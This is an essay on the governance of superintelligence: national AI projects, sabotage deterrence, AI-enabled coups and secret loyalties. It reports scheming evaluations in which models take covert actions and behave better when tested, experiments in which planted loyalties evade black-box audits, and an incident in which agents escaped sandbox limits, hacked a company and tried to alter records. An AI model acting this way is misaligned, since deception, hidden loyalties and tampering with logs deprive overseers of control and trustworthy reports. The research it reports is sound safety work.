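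A 2025 test by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI, provides some evidence on how well models follow written rules. The researchers trained models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting, then looked for covert actions, such as withholding important information. In situations unlike those in the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*.

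That is a large improvement, but at the lower rate for o3, a company that gave its AI a million tasks would still see about 4,000 covert actions. The researchers also found that the models behaved better when they realized they were being tested. The test measured whether models deceive people and did not cover a company asking its own model to help with a coup. A coup plotter could also reword a request until the model agreed. Grok 4 is a less encouraging example. Its written instructions told it to find sources representing all sides, but it still looked up Musk's opinion.

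### Secret loyalties

All of these rules would fail if someone had trained a model to follow them only in public. An AI system has a secret loyalty if it has been trained to secretly serve one person or group. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, lists AI company executives and hostile states among those a model might secretly serve.

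A foreign spy who wants to plant such a loyalty must first break into the company or recruit someone there. *AI Integrity* (2026) notes that insiders already have direct access to the training systems and data. A chief executive might find it easiest, since employees are used to doing what the boss asks.

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies secret loyalties by when they take effect and how much freedom the model has to act. In the simplest kind, a particular phrase triggers one fixed action. In the most dangerous kind, the model constantly looks for chances to help its secret master and decides how to do it. A superintelligence with that kind of loyalty could give excellent advice for years and act for its master only once it was running enough of the government to make a difference.

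In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built a limited version of a secretly loyal AI to see whether auditors could find the loyalty. They trained three sizes of Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, to encourage harmful acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only in a certain kind of conversation. In new conversations of that kind, the models encouraged such acts about 70% of the time. They almost never did so in other conversations or for other politicians, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants.

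The researchers then tried several black-box audits, in which the auditor can talk to a model but can't see its training data or inner workings. They questioned the models directly, tried to trick them into revealing their plans, and ran an automated auditing program on them. When the auditors did not know whom the models served, the first two methods found nothing, and the automated program could not reliably tell the disloyal models from normal ones. This was true even when the auditors knew what kind of conversation would trigger the behavior.

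A short list of likely beneficiaries helps an auditor who suspects a company's chief executive. In the experiment, knowing the politician's name helped somewhat. Direct questioning, the best method, then exposed the loyalty in 7 to 17% of attempts. A few successes in 30 tries should make an auditor suspicious. But when the researchers mixed the disloyal examples into a much larger set of harmless conversations, the success rate fell to 3% or less, although the loyalty remained.

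Checking the training data worked better. The researchers had another AI model rate 100 random conversations from each training set for how worrying they were. When an eighth of the data was disloyal, five of the seven highest-rated conversations came from the disloyal part. When about 3% was disloyal, one of the three highest-rated did. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single such discovery is enough to start an investigation. Instilling the loyalty took about 60,000 training conversations, whereas teaching a model to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase took fewer than 1,000, so a complex loyalty may leave more evidence.

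Access to a model's internals and training data can also help reveal hidden objectives. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, four teams tried to find an objective that colleagues had secretly trained into a model. The three teams with this access succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. But finding a hidden behavior doesn't guarantee that anyone can remove it. In earlier Anthropic experiments, behaviors that researchers had planted survived ordinary safety training.

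Lamerton and Roger used small models with narrow loyalties. A well-funded company could hide a loyalty better, for instance by using training data that looks harmless but still passes the loyalty on. A superintelligent model might also recognize an audit and behave well until it was over. But auditors will have better AI too, and could check every training conversation instead of a sample of 100.

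The methods that worked best all depend on things the company controls. An auditor who can only chat with the finished model is in the same position as the team that failed. Cotra wants a third party to verify that companies comply with both of her rules. To catch a disloyal chief executive, the third party would need a legal right to see the training records and a way to confirm that nobody had altered them.

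## Proposals for a single national superintelligence project

Some people who don't trust private companies with superintelligence want the US government to build it in one national project. They usually compare this to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in secret during the Second World War. Supporters say a single project would be safer from spies and would put a dangerous technology under public authority. Critics say it would give a few officials enormous power and might provoke China into racing or attacking.

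### Two proposals from 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner wants democracies to reach superintelligence before China does. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would have its own AI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his) and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would be constantly monitored and less free to leave.

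He expected the government to work with the companies much as the Pentagon works with Boeing. He did not say who would give the system its orders, only that it needed "a sane chain of command" and not "a random CEO". He suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials because he did not want to repeat the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which most of Congress and even the vice president had not known about.

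Aschenbrenner presented this mainly as a forecast. As of December 2026, the companies are still rivals, and the government influences them in looser ways, such as through the NSA's early access to new models.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar recommendation. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) urged lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Congress would let the executive branch sign long-term contracts with AI and data center companies. The defense secretary would give the project a "DX rating", which makes suppliers fill its orders before anyone else's. The recommendation names no commander or overseer and includes no rules on secrecy.

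All twelve commissioners approved the report, but this part may not have received much thought. Hyperdimensional's *questions unasked and unanswered* points out that the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" seem to appear nowhere else in the report's 800 pages, even though one section covers AI competition with China.

### Gladstone AI's plan

The fullest plan is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), from the consulting firm Gladstone AI. After interviewing more than 100 specialists, Jeremie and Edouard Harris concluded that the Energy Department would probably have to own the project. The NSA, the CIA and other agencies would support it. Private companies would do the daily work, because most of the specialists, including some inside the government, doubted that the government could do it. Officials would supervise the project and monitor its security and chain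 of command.

Harris and Harris modeled their proposal on the command of nuclear weapons, with several people having to approve any major decision. Because a person can ask an AI system for almost anything, whereas a nuclear weapon has only a few settings, they also wanted a way to check the instructions the system received. Once the system became persuasive enough, nobody would be allowed to talk to it alone.

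The overseers would speak to researchers directly so that managers could not filter what they heard, and researchers would have a duty to report problems. But Harris and Harris left some of the hardest questions open, including how many people must agree to a decision and how to remove a leader who seems compromised.

One proposal called for new data centers in remote places, partly because local records and freedom of information requests could reveal too much. The project itself would use too much electricity to be kept secret. The proposal also called for disrupting Chinese AI projects from the beginning, and several passages on this are blacked out in the published version.

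### Calls for public ownership in 2026

The idea of public ownership spread in 2026, mostly in a much weaker form. President Trump said on June 5 that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. In July, OpenAI's Sam Altman was reportedly suggesting that the leading companies each give 5% of their shares to US sovereign funds (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026).

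A 5% stake would give the public some of the profits but almost no control. The chief executive would still command the system, and the company could keep the same secrets. The government would also gain a financial reason not to restrain the company.

The idea had critics on both sides of American politics. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accused Republicans of hypocrisy. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer objected that people call for political control of every major new technology.

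The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for full nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026). He compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argued that it could not be left to "oligarchs". Under nationalization, the president's appointees would presumably command the systems unless Congress arranged otherwise.

People who want public ownership because they distrust billionaires would probably want to see what the project was doing, but Aschenbrenner and Gladstone wanted it kept secret to protect it from Chinese spies.

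### The case for one project

Security is the most practical argument for a single national project. Harris and Harris believe China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies. A researcher told them that people at one company joked about being "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything they did. A company earns little from protecting its models against a foreign intelligence service, and it can't guard a data center with soldiers.

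Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) agrees that one project's models would be harder to steal, but notes that China would also try harder to steal them. The government could instead provide or require better security at several companies. Secrecy doesn't always stop spies, either. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from most of Congress.

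One project might also take fewer risks. A company that sees signs that its next model will be hard to control may want to delay training by three months, but it may lose its lead if its rivals carry on. A single project would have no American rivals. But competition also encourages companies to look for faults in each other's models and to publish safety research. Forethought thinks regulation could prevent much of the harm from racing even if the projects stay separate.

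A merger's effect on the race with China is less clear. If American companies pooled their chips, they might get far enough ahead to slow down later. But a merged project could be bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own companies.

The best argument for a national project is that elected governments have centuries of practice at controlling armed force. Aschenbrenner points out that the US military already has the means to seize power, but that laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders prevent it. Nobody tries to make nuclear weapons safer by distributing them among several companies. He adds that the special arrangements AI companies made to govern themselves "collapsed the first time they were tested", apparently referring to OpenAI's failed attempt to fire Altman.

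A project that Congress set up could also have better oversight than the agencies' current dealings with AI companies. The order that gave the NSA early access did not provide for outside review, but a law could require Senate-confirmed leaders, inspectors and regular reports to Congress.

### Fewer people who can refuse

This argument relies on military restraint, which depends on people who might refuse orders. But Aschenbrenner himself expects that a dictator or chief executive with superintelligence could act without those people. A government official in charge of the same system could too.

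Suppose a president who has lost an election orders the project to cut off electricity to cities where people are protesting. Today, grid operators, soldiers and government lawyers could all refuse. With a single national project, the order might need approval from only two or three officials the president had chosen. Harris and Harris, who support strong government involvement, warn that a political appointee on a four-year term could become more powerful than any leader in history.

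*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the AI would need principles that override its operators' orders. Such principles would help only if the people in charge could not retrain the system, as is also true of a company's rules for its own models.

### No rival able to check the system

Nobody outside a single project would have an equally good AI system for checking its work. The experts most likely to find a secret loyalty would all work for the same organization. The project would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker ones.

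Forethought describes some ways to limit the power of a single national project. Several companies could adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and the law could stop the project from lobbying or buying advertisements. But a company sells its best models because it would otherwise lose customers, whereas a government project would do so only while its rules required it, and officials could change those rules once the project was powerful enough to ignore objections.

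Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. It also says that no one should be very confident that merging would be good. Much depends on how independent the companies would remain without a merger, since three companies that all obeyed the same president would do little to check his power.

### Why a national project might provoke an attack

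Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing China to superintelligence undermines itself. They accept its assumptions that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. On those assumptions, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. If their spies could steal its results, the United States would gain no lead, and if not, the two countries might attack the data centers before the project was finished.

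The United States could avoid this dilemma in three ways, none of them promising. Its rivals might not realize how important superintelligence was, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but it would be too large to hide. Or China might see no need to attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time to be careful.

The United States would still face dangers if it won the race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would have to improve extremely fast to give one country a decisive advantage, and that this is when people are most likely to lose control of it. If the people running the project kept control, they would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China.

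Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, share Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's concern that the United States might start the race it wants to win. Harris and Harris reply that China would steal from or sabotage any American company that came close to building superintelligence, with or without a national project.

The military assumption is also doubtful. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countries could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. If he is right, countries have less reason to race or attack, though leaders who wrongly believed otherwise might still do both.

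### Whether two rivals could both hold back

Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Many people instead compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The table uses the numbers from Katzke and Futerman's example to show how good each outcome is for one country.

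| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This country races | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9 (about 11%). Inspections could therefore miss a lot and still give each side enough confidence to keep an agreement.

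The result depends on the value of 2 assigned to winning the race alone. Katzke and Futerman set it low because the winner might lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. If a government valued winning alone at 9, it would hold back only if it were more than 50% sure that its rival would too. If it valued winning alone at more than 10, it would always race. The main disagreement is therefore about how good winning would be. Aschenbrenner, who hopes a large lead would buy time for safety, would presumably choose a much higher number.

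Katzke and Futerman also give an example of how trust could fail. A government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. But it sees a 20% risk that China will build superintelligence if it doesn't, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. It would therefore build the system, knowing that this might kill everyone.

### How deterrence by sabotage would work

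In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, oppose a Manhattan Project for AI. They argue that a compound in the desert would be easy to see from space and attack. They think countries will hold back from a race because each expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate the world. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

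They argue that if the United States built and controlled a superintelligence, China would be at its mercy. If the United States lost control of it, China would be in danger along with everyone else. China would therefore have good reason to stop the project whether or not it thought the Americans could control the superintelligence. The United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project.

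Hendrycks and colleagues argue that stopping a project would be fairly easy. A country would begin by spying on the developer. It might then secretly damage the training process or make chips fail more often. If that was not enough, it could openly attack the data center's cooling or power supply, first by hacking and finally with missiles. Building the data center underground would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

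A government that expected all this would have little reason to try for dominance. Neither side would need to sign a treaty, but both could make mistakes less likely by explaining in advance what they would attack and why, putting data centers far from cities, and letting inspectors confirm that a site was only serving ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a way to gain time for better verification, not a permanent solution.

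### Problems with detection, thresholds and escalation

A country can sabotage an AI project only if it can find it. Satellite images can reveal a huge data center, but not what the AI inside is doing. If a better training method needed much less hardware, a dangerous project could fit in an ordinary-looking building. Spies might still discover it, but a government that depends on them could miss a real project or attack a harmless one.

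Even with perfect information, the two sides would have to agree on what justifies an attack. A nuclear test is a clear event, but AI improves a little with each model, and companies use the same systems to write customers' software and to speed up their own research. A state that attacked early might destroy a commercial product, while waiting might give the AI time to learn to defend itself. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting thresholds and monitoring rival projects among the "wicked problems" that no technical fix can solve.

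The nuclear comparison is also flawed because nuclear deterrence threatens revenge for an attack that has already happened, while this kind requires a country to strike first over what its rival might soon do. Governments have often been unwilling to take that risk. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It didn't do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

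Destroying a data center in an attack may only delay the project, because a developer can store copies of a model elsewhere. The victim would have to guess whether a cyberattack was limited sabotage or the start of a war. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already damaged its systems, and so overestimate its chances of winning.

Sabotage may still discourage a very large and obvious project. It seems less reliable against several companies that improve their models gradually, which is how the United States develops AI now.

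### Joint projects and international agreements

Governments could also build superintelligence together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines this idea, and its *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty. The member governments would share command of the system, perhaps by voting on its most important uses. Each would have its own staff in the project, which would make it harder for one president to misuse the system secretly.

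If several countries shared a project, the country hosting the chips could seize them. Members could divide the chips among several countries, but intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that the links between distant sites would be too easy to attack. A partner's promises may not last, either. Aschenbrenner suggests an alliance modeled on the 1943 Quebec Agreement, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and agreed not to use it without each other's consent. In 1946, Congress stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets, even with Britain.

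Countries could instead agree not to build superintelligence yet. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead governments to a moratorium. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt this, because armies want some of the abilities that a moratorium would ban, such as hacking. Harris and Harris say that no national security professional they interviewed took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They would consider it only with chips that could prove how people were using them, which they thought were years away. Katzke and Futerman think that satellites, inspectors and whistleblowers could provide enough evidence in the meantime, as long as superintelligence still required enormous data centers.

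Britain has made a more modest proposal. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

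The United States, China and Russia all belong to the G20, so the proposal would include the three governments that people fear most. It would leave each country's AI under its current controllers. The G20 can't force its members to keep their promises, and a rule that humans must stay in control would allow any human to be in control, including a dictator with a perfectly obedient superintelligence. The independent checks could matter more if they applied to governments' own systems and the inspectors came from outside the country.

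## The argument that any single controller is dangerous

People who fear the NSA, the Chinese government or an AI company usually point to something about that controller, such as its past behavior or the weakness of the courts that might stop it. A more general argument concludes that nobody should be the only controller of a superintelligence, however good their record. It has five premises:

1. Rulers have always needed many people's cooperation, and the possibility of refusal has restrained them.
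2. AI could replace those people.
3. A sole controller could make the AI loyal to itself.
4. A large enough lead in AI would leave no outside rival able to stop the controller.
5. Nobody is reliably good enough to hold power that others cannot correct.

### Refusal as a check on rulers

A ruler can't personally arrest protesters, collect taxes and keep the trains running. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and millions of workers went on strike. Kapp gave up after four days.

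The leaders of the 1991 Soviet coup had much more force than their opponent, Boris Yeltsin, but they called off an attack on the parliament because they were almost certain their troops would not obey, according to the historian Danny Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017).

But people often obey even when they could safely refuse. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion ordered nearly 500 men to round up and shoot the Jews of a Polish town, and offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it. According to the historian Christopher Browning, about a dozen accepted the offer.

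Soldiers who refuse to join a coup may do so mainly because they expect it to fail, rather than out of conscience. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, about half of which failed. He concluded that a coup is a coordination game, in which each player wants to make the same choice as the others. Few officers want to fight their own army, so they join whichever side they expect to win. Most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana said that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose.

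Plotters therefore try to make their success look certain. They seize a radio station and announce that the army is already with them. Singh calls this tactic "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. Sometimes they gather the top commanders, tell them that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup, and see whether anyone objects.

Orbach thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing beliefs and crowds. Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana. In Germany in July 1944, even the plotters assumed that ordinary soldiers would not follow them while Hitler was alive. In Turkey in 2016, rebels took over a television station and declared victory, but the president addressed the country through an aide's phone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks.

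A ruler can't be sure in advance who will obey an order, whatever reasons people may have for refusing. This uncertainty makes some orders too risky to give, though it doesn't prevent every atrocity.

### How AI could remove the need for cooperation

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest account of how AI could end this uncertainty. Leaders might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey those leaders. Someone might instead make the systems secretly loyal to one person. Or a few people might keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan political campaigns, hack their opponents or design weapons.

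Forethought estimates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, one project could run between one and ten billion copies by 2030. Each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person.

So far, the best evidence that AI can replace people comes from AI companies themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures, in which the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Programming is unusually easy to automate, though, because a computer can check much of the work. Nobody has shown that AI could run a police force, and no army can yet replace its soldiers with machines.

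Making the AI loyal would take some effort too. Forethought expects people to insist that military and government systems obey the law and not only their leaders. But leaders have legitimate authority, and it is hard to write rules for every case. If a president and a court disagree about whether an order is legal, for example, someone has to decide in advance which of them the systems will obey, and during a war the president might make that decision.

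An AI's secret loyalty to one person could spread with very little human help. A chief executive might tell the company's internal AI to make the next generation of models loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, until one of them designed software for the army. Researchers have already hidden narrow loyalties in small models, and xAI has changed its chatbot's political answers, so the premise that developers can shape a model's allegiances is already true in a limited form. But the scenario depends on a sole controller, because a chief executive who needed three other people's approval to retrain a model would have to persuade them first.

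### A president with a robot army

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Davidson described how an American president might use openly loyal machines to seize power.

One scenario begins with rising tension between the United States and China. The US army is hurrying to replace soldiers with robots and drones that need no human operator. The president says that military machines have always followed orders and that these should obey the commander in chief. Critics warn that he could use them to stage a coup, but he has many supporters and a habit of punishing opponents, and he gets his way. In a similar scenario in the Forethought report, developers train the machines to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first.

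At first, little seems to change. Then the president begins to ignore limits on his power. When people protest, he orders the drones to clear the streets, an order human soldiers might have refused. He replaces uncooperative officials with AI and jails a few who resist. It gradually becomes obvious that nobody can stop him.

Political scientists call this an executive coup, or self-coup, because the person who seizes power already leads the government. Davidson's main historical example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades before its elected leaders removed the limits on their power. The president in his story doesn't need a brilliant AI adviser, because "the strategy was just quite obvious".

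A president with military robots that always obey him doesn't have to recruit officers who might report him, as an ordinary plotter would. The robots could also lead undecided officers to join him. Suppose an army has 100 units, and each human commander will join a coup once ten other units have joined. If all the units have human commanders, no coup starts because none of them will go first. If ten units consist of the president's robots, the other 90 commanders all have a reason to join. Davidson thinks control of a tenth of the force could be enough even if the rest did nothing.

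Plotters could also use AI to manipulate what officers believe. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army relies on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it and have it tell everyone at once that the coup already has broad support. These messages would be harder for a president to counter by phone than a television broadcast.

The last difference is that, after the coup, new rulers with enough AI could run the economy without the people who opposed them. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because it was unpopular and depended on the rest of society.

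But the president first needs Congress to pay for the robots, engineers to write their rules and generals to accept them. All of these people can still refuse. Forethought therefore wants safeguards in place before AI is good enough to help with a coup.

### Why the premise about a large lead is the weakest

Chan and colleagues argue that countries, companies and parts of a government can restrain each other only as long as none becomes far more capable than the rest. Cotra suggested that a lead of a few months could grow into a gap that large if AI took over AI research.

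Whether progress would speed up depends partly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Economists measure this with *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is above 1, each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to make the next one come faster; otherwise, when it is below 1, progress gradually slows even after AI has taken over all the research. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If nothing else got in the way, AI would be improving ten times as fast as now within about a year and a half of full automation.

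Other obstacles may well prevent such an acceleration or limit the advantage it brings. Researchers must run experiments to test their ideas, and if these need more computing power as models grow, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause the acceleration. Training a leading model can also take three months or more. Rivals could also steal the results, so some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect any advantage to be brief. Forethought replies that a leader could protect its lead by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them.

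This is the weakest of the five premises because it depends on an acceleration that nobody has yet seen and on the assumption that better software would quickly bring physical power. The leading companies are currently only months apart.

But the president in Davidson's story could become a dictator at home without a lead over China. He needs only enough force to defeat other Americans, and the army he already commands could provide it. A large lead matters mainly to someone who wants to rule other countries too, or to a company that wants to overpower its own government.

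### How citizens could lose their influence without a coup

Ordinary people could also lose their influence gradually, without anyone planning to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues think the need to educate workers helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies.

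US workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century, and taxes on wages and personal incomes supply more than four fifths of federal revenue. If AI did most of the work, revenue would come mainly from the owners of AI, and the government would lose little by neglecting everyone else. Strikes would hurt only the strikers. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft the laws and explain what they meant.

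Carvalho compares this to what happened to Japan's samurai, whose skill with swords stopped mattering once peasant conscripts had modern rifles. He fears that the people who control AI will have no reason to pay everyone else a basic income, and that they may undo reforms such as public education.

Oil-rich countries provide some evidence that governments can ignore their people more easily when they don't need their taxes. Rulers who live on oil revenue can use it to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal, and many of these countries are dictatorships. But Norway has stayed democratic since it found oil in 1969, probably in part because it already had strong institutions.

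In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios like this one include every way one problem could worsen another, but few ways people might notice and fight back. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the AI arrives.

The Industrial Revolution partly supports him. Carvalho notes that advanced economies built welfare states to stave off socialist revolution, so popular anger did change government policy. This pressure worked because workers could strike and armies needed recruits. People who wait to resist until AI has replaced them as workers and soldiers will have much less bargaining power.

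Having many controllers would not prevent this gradual loss of influence and might speed it up. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push governments towards automation, because a country that kept people in its army and offices might fall behind those that replaced them.

### Whether a good or elected controller would be safe

Some people would trust a particular leader, or at least a democratic government, to control a superintelligence alone. Powerful people do sometimes restrain themselves. George Washington gave up command of his army in 1783, when he might have used it to take over the government.

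Even if a sole controller could be trusted, each successor would have to be trustworthy too. Suppose that 95% of possible leaders would never abuse this power, and that each new leader is chosen at random. The chance that ten in a row would all behave well is about 60% (0.95^10). Voters in a working democracy can remove a bad leader at the next election, but the first bad leader to control an obedient superintelligence might never have to leave office.

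A good leader could try to avoid this by having the AI preserve his values after his death, but that would preserve his mistakes too. If the most admired statesmen of 1800 could have made their values permanent, women might still be unable to vote.

Electing the person who controls a superintelligent AI helps only while voters can also remove that person, because an executive coup starts with a legitimate officeholder. The features that Sania and colleagues linked to authoritarian rule, in democracies as well as dictatorships, did not depend on advanced AI.

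This premise is fairly strong because it requires only that we can't identify in advance, with enough confidence, a person or institution that will never need correcting. It can hold even if power doesn't corrupt everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats a loss of human influence as permanent only if people also lose every realistic way of getting it back. A flawed government is much less dangerous if people can still replace it.

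### The case for a single world authority

The strongest argument for a single controller is that it could prevent war, including a nuclear war that could kill billions of people. Nick Bostrom thought that a singleton, a world order with one highest decision-maker, could end arms races and solve problems that rival countries can't.

Rendall and colleagues describe such a change as one from "anarchy to hierarchy". They also mention a less drastic way AI could make peace more likely, by helping countries monitor arms control agreements and make promises they couldn't later break. Governments might then get some of the benefits of a singleton without giving one controller power over all of them.

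Peace between countries doesn't protect people from their own government. The Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people in China without any war. Some East Germans escaped to the West, but under a bad world government there would be nowhere to escape to. Chan and colleagues also warn that rivals could attack first, so trying to create a world government might cause the war it was meant to prevent.

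A more limited authority might have only one job, such as stopping anyone from building a pathogen that could kill most people. It would not collect taxes or control the police. But it would need very powerful AI to enforce its decisions, and might use the same AI to take on other jobs. Its members would need to keep a way to stop it, such as control over its chips. A singleton with such checks is easier to justify than one that nobody can challenge.

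### The danger of giving everyone superintelligence

Giving everyone the same AI would prevent a monopoly, but could be even more dangerous. In a 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world", Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear explosion from simple materials. A few murderous people could have destroyed many cities. He suggested that the world might survive such an invention only with extremely intrusive policing and strong global government.

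If one person in a million would kill everyone given the chance, there are about 8,000 such people in the world. A superintelligence that did whatever its user asked could give all of them the means to do it.

Davidson told Filan that he considers AI-enabled coups a more important risk than AI-enabled biological terrorism, though he had not compared them in depth. Very few people want to kill everybody, and most people, including the powerful, want to stop those who do. But many people want more power, and some of them already run governments or AI companies. His view may be right for the next few years, while companies still restrict what their models will do, but it doesn't show that universal access to a superintelligence would be safe.

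A better answer is to share some abilities more widely than others. Forethought makes these recommendations:

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Designing weapons | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking | First those who protect critical systems, then more people once the worst flaws are gone |
| AI research | Employees from several teams, and outside auditors |
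| Political strategy | The public where possible, or else a wide group that includes all political parties |

Giving a few additional, carefully chosen groups access to a dangerous ability slightly increases the number of people who could misuse it, but greatly reduces the chance that one group will have it alone. Forethought also warns against assuming that an ability is safe because everyone is banned from using it, since an insider who gets around the ban becomes the only person with access.

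### If nobody can control the AI

Another objection is that a superintelligence might not obey anyone, so it wouldn't matter who was supposed to control it. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents were supposed to work separately on hacking tests. The agents instead coordinated through an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done.

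Davidson replies that a would-be dictator needs only to believe that he controls the AI. He would be foolish to give an army to an AI he knew was unreliable, but if he wrongly trusted it, he could use it to stage a successful coup. The AI might later take power from him.

The objection weakens the premise that a controller can make the AI loyal. It also gives the controller a selfish reason to accept outside inspection, since an auditor looking for a secret loyalty to someone else might find that the AI had aims of its own. If the AI escaped everyone's control, it would matter less who the controller had been, but the controller might already have affected how much testing the AI got and whether anyone had given it weapons.

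### What AI could do for citizens

AI will also give ordinary people new ways to check the powerful. In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) expects citizens to use AI to compare politicians' statements with the evidence and with their earlier promises. In an experiment with about 3,000 people, those who used AI to look into political questions got better at telling true information from false. In Brazil, activists built a program called Rosie that searches politicians' expense claims for suspicious payments and publishes what it finds.

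These benefits are real but modest. The people in the experiment learned about as much from AI as others did from a web search. And knowing that a minister has stolen money is useful only if somebody can prosecute him or vote him out.

Singh's work suggests that AI could help more by letting officers find out anonymously whether most of their colleagues oppose a coup. Plotters succeed by making everyone think that everyone else has given in, and a trustworthy AI system could show officers that this was false. But if the plotters controlled the system, they could make it report that most officers supported the coup.

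Page's own hopes similarly depend on AI that serves each user and on competition that stops companies from slanting its answers. Otherwise, he says, a government could assign one AI agent to watch every citizen. AI strengthens citizens most when they have good systems that their government and its allies don't control.

### Which version of the argument survives

A ban on single controllers would rule out some fairly safe arrangements and allow some dangerous ones. For example, a joint project whose member countries each had to approve important orders would be a single controller, but no single leader could easily misuse it. If the United States and China each had a superintelligence, neither would be the only controller, yet either government could use its system to replace everyone at home who might refuse an order.

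The more defensible conclusion is that nobody should control a superintelligence without checks. Other people must be able to see how the controller is using it, block a dangerous order, and remove whoever gave it. They can't do this reliably if they depend on the controller for their jobs, their information or their own AI. For example, a legislature that got its only good AI from the project it was inspecting would have trouble finding out whether the project's staff were lying.

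For this reason, it usually helps to have several strong developers, as long as they don't all answer to the same president.

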